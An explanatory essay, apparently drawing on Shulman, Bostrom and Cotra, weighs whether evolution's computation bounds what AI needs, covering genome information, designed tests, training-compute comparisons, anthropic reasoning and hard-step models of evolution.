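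The number of animals depends on food and space, not on what a search for intelligence requires. Insects are numerous because each one needs very little to eat. If the soil had supported only a tenth as many worms, Cotra's total would be ten times smaller, but there is no reason to think humans would have been less intelligent.

Evolution's search also did not require all the time it took. An elephant takes more than a decade to grow up, but a simulated animal could mature faster. Other delays came from the planet's chemistry. Shulman and Bostrom give the example of oxygen-breathing life, which could not start until microbes had spent hundreds of millions of years adding oxygen to the air.

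### What the genome leaves to learning

Evolution probably controls only part of the human genome's 6e9 bits (750 megabytes). According to Hledík and colleagues, less than 15 per cent of the genome is under detectable selection, which leaves at most 9e8 bits, or about 110 megabytes. That part probably holds less than two bits per letter, since different sequences can often do the same job. The rest of the genome may still contain a good deal of information spread over many sites, each with a tiny effect.

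The brain's synapses hold 4.7e14 bits, about 500,000 times as much as the selected part of the genome. If all of the difference came from learning over 1e9 seconds, a person would have to store 470,000 bits per second. The two optic nerves, with about a million fibres each, could deliver that much if each fibre carried a quarter of a bit per second. People probably learn much less, because many details of their synapses may be accidental.

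The instructions that evolution had to find take up less space than many video games, but short instructions can still be hard to find. A string of only 100 bits has about 1e30 possible values, and someone who had to guess the whole string at once might have to try nearly all of them. Selection can need far fewer tries if a partly correct string already gives an animal some advantage. How much search evolution needed depends mainly on whether such partial successes led all the way to human intelligence, and we can't infer that from the size of the genome.

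### Effort that went on other things

Evolution was not trying to produce intelligence. Shulman and Bostrom list several ways in which an engineer running an evolutionary search could avoid its waste:

- **Other traits.** Much of selection's effect went into things like immune systems, which have to keep changing because parasites do.
- **The costs of intelligence.** A cleverer animal may lose out because its brain uses more energy or takes longer to mature. In a very dangerous place, it may die before it can use what it has learned.
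- **Repeated failures.** The same lethal mutations occur again and again. Evolution keeps no record of them, and cannot infer from one harmful mutation that a similar one will probably be harmful too.
- **Dead ends.** A species can get stuck with a design that every small change makes worse. An engineer could notice this and start again elsewhere, or set a series of tests that become gradually harder.

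Shulman and Bostrom could not estimate how much computation all this would save, and wrote that it might be 5, 10 or 25 orders of magnitude. A saving of 5 orders of magnitude would reduce Cotra's total to 1e36 FLOP, and a saving of 10 would reduce it to 1e31. A saving of 25 would reduce it to 1e16 FLOP, which a brain running at 1e15 FLOP/s performs in ten seconds. A saving that large is believable only for the highest estimates of the evolution total, which include detailed simulations of every neuron.

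These inefficiencies are good evidence that intelligence did not require everything evolution did. They are weaker evidence that engineers could easily remove the waste, because engineers would first have to know which parts were wasteful. For example, an arms race with a parasite probably has little to do with intelligence, but an arms race with a predator or a rival may have been one of its causes.

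### Designed tests and the natural world

Natural selection tests abilities less thoroughly than the premise implies. It doesn't remove errors that have no effect on survival or reproduction, such as the belief, common for most of history, that the Sun went round the Earth. Chance also affects the result, since even the most capable animal in a population can die in a flood. A designed test can check skills that rarely matter in the wild, and can give every candidate the same problem many times to reduce the effect of luck.

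A copy of nature would also select for fast reflexes and sharp eyesight, which is one reason Shulman and Bostrom prefer an environment designed around abstract reasoning. They add that testing a candidate could take far less computation than simulating its whole life. An hour-long test is about 260,000 times shorter than a thirty-year life. The actual saving would be smaller, because a candidate has to learn before it can pass.

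A sceptic would reply that designed tests produce narrow abilities. Chess programs play far better than any human, but the methods that make them good at chess are of little use for anything else. Designed tests also have loopholes. In the 1990s, when Karl Sims evolved simulated creatures and rewarded them for moving fast, some grew tall and gained speed by falling over instead of walking. The natural world has fewer loopholes of this kind, because an animal also has to survive after it falls.

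A single simple test is not enough, as the sceptic says, but that doesn't mean the tests have to take place in nature. They seem to need only to be varied and hard to cheat, and some artificial tests are stricter than anything in the wild. Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs, rejects every invalid step, including errors that would never harm an animal. The sceptic's best case is physical skill, because touch, friction and soft materials are hard to simulate well.

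### Training runs compared with lifetimes

AI systems provide a direct test of how much computation it takes to produce humanlike abilities. Their developers start with one network and adjust all its parameters with gradient methods, rather than breeding networks. A language model learns by predicting the next token, and each token typically supplies a few bits of information about how to improve the prediction. A single sentence may therefore supply more bits than many generations of mammals would gain under Yudkowsky's limit.

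The research organisation Epoch AI estimates that the computation used to train leading language models has grown about fivefold each year since 2020. In mid-2026 the largest training run it knew of was for xAI's Grok 4, at about 5e26 FLOP. An earlier version, Grok 3, was the first model it estimated at more than 1e26, in February 2025. Parekh's newsletter article *AI* (2026), which draws on calculations by the New York Times, gives figures of nearly 1e27 for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and 1.8e19 for GPT-1, OpenAI's model from 2018.

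The table compares these training runs with the 1e24 FLOP that a brain performs in thirty years at 1e15 FLOP/s.

| | Total FLOP | Number of lifetimes |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-1 (2018) | 1.8e19 | 0.00002 |
| One human lifetime | 1e24 | 1 |
| GPT-4 (2023) | 2.1e25 | 21 |
| Grok 4 (2025) | 5e26 | 500 |
| GPT-6 Astra (2026) | nearly 1e27 | nearly 1,000 |
| All humans | 1e35 | 1e11 |
| Evolution, by Cotra's estimate | 1e41 | 1e17 |

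The result depends on how fast the brain computes. At 1e17 FLOP/s, the top of Carlsmith's range, a lifetime of brain computation comes to 1e26 FLOP, and GPT-6 Astra's training used nearly ten times that. At 1e18 FLOP/s, it used about one lifetime's worth. Either way, its training used only about a hundred-trillionth of Cotra's total for evolution, even though models of its generation can do software tasks that take skilled people a day or more.

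The computation used in a single training run doesn't include earlier experiments and failed models, which are the closest thing in AI research to evolution's discarded designs. But even if these used a thousand times as much computation as GPT-6 Astra's training, the total would be about 1e30 FLOP, a hundred-billionth of 1e41.

No computer could perform 1e41 FLOP with present technology. If training runs kept growing fivefold each year, they would reach that size in about 20 years. But at the efficiency of an AI server with B200 chips, a run that large would use 2e28 joules, about as much energy as Earth absorbs from sunlight in 5,000 years.

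Progress has also not depended only on larger training runs. According to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, earlier GPT models were each about 100 times larger than the one before. If OpenAI had continued that trend, the first stage of GPT-5's training would have used 1e27 FLOP, but the company broke with the trend in 2025. GPT-4.5, a very large model released earlier that year, had disappointed many users. Josh You, an analyst at Epoch AI, thinks OpenAI found GPT-4.5 worse at coding than a smaller model from Anthropic.

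### Models that learn from human text

The main objection to this comparison is that the models learn from text written by people, whose brains evolved. On this view, evolution's 1e41 FLOP should count towards the training of every language model, because the text would not exist without evolution.

The objection is correct about how the models came to exist, but a person's education depends on the past in the same way. Nobody works out calculus, farming and the alphabet alone, and what most people learn in a lifetime includes the results of billions of earlier lives. If inherited knowledge counts towards the computation needed to produce a model, it should count for an educated adult too, and the lifetime figure of 1e24 is also too low.

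A child hears perhaps 100 million words by adolescence, while large language models train on more than 10 trillion tokens. The child also learns from sight, touch and action, but part of the difference probably comes from learning rules that evolution put in the genome. Engineers have used less efficient rules and made up for it with more data. This is good evidence that evolution found valuable learning rules, and that a system can reach many of the same abilities without them.

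Self-play gives a clearer answer to the objection, but only for narrow tasks. In 2017 Google DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero learned Go by playing against itself, starting with the rules but no human games. After three days and 4.9 million games, it won 100 games to none against the version that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol. That is far more practice than any human player gets, but far less than millions of years of selection. Go has exact rules and a clear winner, so a computer can run millions of games quickly.

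Reinforcement learning extends this approach to more useful tasks. A language model tries to solve a problem, a program checks the answer, and training makes successful attempts more likely. The model can discover methods that nobody taught it, as long as a computer can check the results. But general-purpose models have already learned from enormous amounts of human text before this stage, so their success doesn't show that the same training would work without it.

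AI provides strong evidence that producing human-like abilities today does not take a search on evolution's scale, because people can use what evolution and earlier generations have already found. How much search it took to produce intelligence the first time, with no minds to learn from, remains open, and AI is only weak evidence on that question.

### What Earth's success can show

Human intelligence evolved on one planet, in one history of life, which might seem to show that an evolutionary search of that size is normally enough to produce it.

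Shulman's *What can evolution tell us about the feasibility of artificial intelligence?* uses sonar to show why we can't conclude that intelligence is easy to evolve just because it evolved on Earth. If sonar, which bats and dolphins use to find their way by echoes, were extremely hard to evolve, most planets with intelligent life would not have it. Finding it on Earth is therefore evidence that it is fairly easy to evolve. The same reasoning fails for intelligence, because only planets where intelligence evolved have anyone to ask the question. This bias is called an observation selection effect.

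Shulman and Bostrom describe an extreme possibility, which they call Hard Intelligence, in which evolution produces human-level intelligence on only one in 10^1000 of the planets that have life. People on such a planet would see that every step toward intelligence had succeeded in their own past, just as they would if intelligence evolved almost everywhere.

The possibility matters because Cotra's total covers only one planet. If one such planet in ten produces intelligence, the average is 1e42 FLOP per success. If one in a million does, the average is 1e47, and under Hard Intelligence the number would have more than a thousand digits. But if intelligence evolves easily, Earth may have used far more search than it needed. Cotra's total is therefore neither a lower nor an upper bound on the computation that the search could require.

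### Two ways to reason from existing

Philosophers disagree about whether our existence is evidence that intelligence evolves easily. Shulman and Bostrom explain the two main views with a coin toss. God creates ten people in rooms numbered 1 to 10 if the coin lands heads, and a thousand people in rooms 1 to 1,000 if it lands tails. You wake up, find that your room is one of the first ten, and have to judge how likely it is that the coin landed heads.

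Under the **self-sampling assumption**, you reason as if you were a random member of some group of observers, such as everyone in the rooms. Before you see your room number, heads and tails are equally likely. If the coin landed heads, everyone is in the first ten rooms, but if it landed tails, only 1 per cent are. Seeing that your room is one of the first ten therefore makes heads 100 times as likely as tails, which gives heads a probability of 100/101.

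Under the **self-indication assumption**, your existence is also evidence for possibilities with more observers. Before you see the number, tails is 100 times as likely as heads, because it creates 100 times as many people. Seeing a low number favours heads by the same factor, so the probability of heads is one half.

The self-sampling and self-indication assumptions can lead to completely different conclusions about how hard it is for intelligence to evolve. If you apply the self-sampling assumption to all evolved intelligent beings, your existence is not evidence either way, because every such being lives on a planet where intelligence evolved, however rare those planets are. Under the self-indication assumption, a universe where intelligence is common contains about 10^1000 times as many observers like us, so it is that many times more likely to be ours. Almost no evidence from biology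 could outweigh such a factor.

Shulman gives an example that makes the self-indication assumption seem natural. A radio station tosses a coin and phones one random number from the directory if it lands heads, or 100 if it lands tails. If your phone rings, you should think tails much more likely. It is less clear that existing is evidence in the same way, because nobody can notice that they don't exist, as people can notice that their phone didn't ring.

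The self-indication assumption also has consequences that many people find hard to accept. It implies that if there is any chance the universe contains infinitely many observers like you, you should be certain that it does. Even someone who accepts the assumption can't conclude that intelligence evolves as easily as possible. If intelligence usually appeared early, few observers would find themselves on a planet where it took 4.5 billion years, and aliens might have settled Earth before humans evolved.

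Neither assumption is established, so the fact that humans evolved is weak evidence about how much search was needed. The details of how they evolved are more useful.

### Clever octopuses and crows

If intelligence evolved separately in several branches of animals, a single lucky ancestor can't explain all of it. The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses, which lived at least 560 million years ago, was a tiny worm-like animal with an extremely simple nervous system. Octopuses later evolved large nervous systems, good memories and the ability to use tools. The branch that led to crows split from the human branch about 300 million years ago, and the branch that led to elephants split from it about 100 million years ago. A captive crow named Betty, without training, bent a straight wire into a hook and used it to lift a bucket of food out of a tube.

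People would find intelligence among their own ancestors however hard it was to evolve, but this selection effect doesn't explain why octopuses are intelligent too. Shulman and Bostrom therefore conclude that memory, learning and tool use were probably not extremely hard to evolve once simple nervous systems existed.

This conclusion covers only the evolution that came after these animals' common ancestor. That ancestor already had neurons, which are usually thought to have evolved only once. It may also have had some less obvious advantage. Eyes, for example, evolved separately in many branches, but they all use light-sensitive proteins inherited from a shared ancestor. If early neurons happened to be unusually good material for building large brains, every intelligent animal on Earth would owe its intelligence to the same accident.

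There could also be a hard step between a crow's abilities and a person's. An octopus brain may work in a way that can't develop much further, just as a chess program can't develop into a scientist. No other living species has reached the human level, but this is only weak evidence of a hard step, because the first species to get there may prevent others from following. Humans spread over most of the planet, and all their closest relatives died out.

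### Counting improbable steps

Earth has been habitable for around 4.4 billion years and may remain so for another 1.1 billion, so humans appeared about four-fifths of the way through. If intelligence like ours normally evolved very quickly, it would probably have appeared much earlier.

The physicist Brandon Carter went further and concluded that the usual time for intelligence to evolve is probably much longer than any planet stays habitable, and that Earth was very lucky. He reasoned that this time has no obvious connection with how long a star keeps a planet habitable, so it could be far shorter or far longer, and that humans' late arrival makes a far shorter time unlikely. The argument depends heavily on how likely one thought very long times were before considering when humans arrived.

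A related model limits how often Earth can have been lucky. The economist Robin Hanson compares evolution to someone with an hour to pick five locks by trial and error. Some of the locks would normally take much longer than an hour, and we hear only about successful attempts. In those attempts, a lock that usually takes ten hours and one that usually takes a hundred will each have opened in about the same fraction of an hour. The time left at the end will also be about as long as the time between one hard lock and the next.

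In evolution, a hard step is one that would normally take longer than the planet's whole habitable period. The chance of completing n hard steps in time t is proportional to tⁿ. Among planets that succeed at all, the share that do so in the first four-fifths of the available time is therefore 0.8ⁿ:

| Hard steps | Share that succeed this early |
|---|---|
| 1 | 80% |
| 3 | 51% |
| 7 | 21% |
| 20 | 1% |
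| 100 | 0.00000002% |

Shulman concludes that probably no more than seven evolutionary improvements each required extraordinary luck. Hundreds are very unlikely, because evolution would then almost always have taken nearly all the time available.

Under the model, it is also unlikely that several hard steps came late. If there were seven and the last produced human intelligence, the other six could have happened at any time in the previous 4.4 billion years. The chance that one of them happened in the 6 million years since the split from chimpanzees is less than 1 per cent. The chance that one happened since the first primates, which appeared 85 million years ago or less, is at most about 11 per cent.

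Some kinds of luck would not show up in the dates. Suppose nervous systems evolve easily, but most early designs can never support human-level intelligence, and whichever design comes first drives out the rest. Most planets would then be stuck with a poor design, while those where human-level intelligence evolved would have a history much like Earth's.

The timing also doesn't show how improbable a single step was. A hard step could succeed on one planet in ten or one in 10^1000, and the dates would look the same. If the step happened before the first brains, as the origin of life and of complex cells did, engineers don't have to repeat it, because they already have computers. If it was a hidden feature of early neurons, engineers might have to find that feature themselves, and neither Earth's history nor Cotra's 1e41 FLOP can be used to estimate how long a blind search would take.
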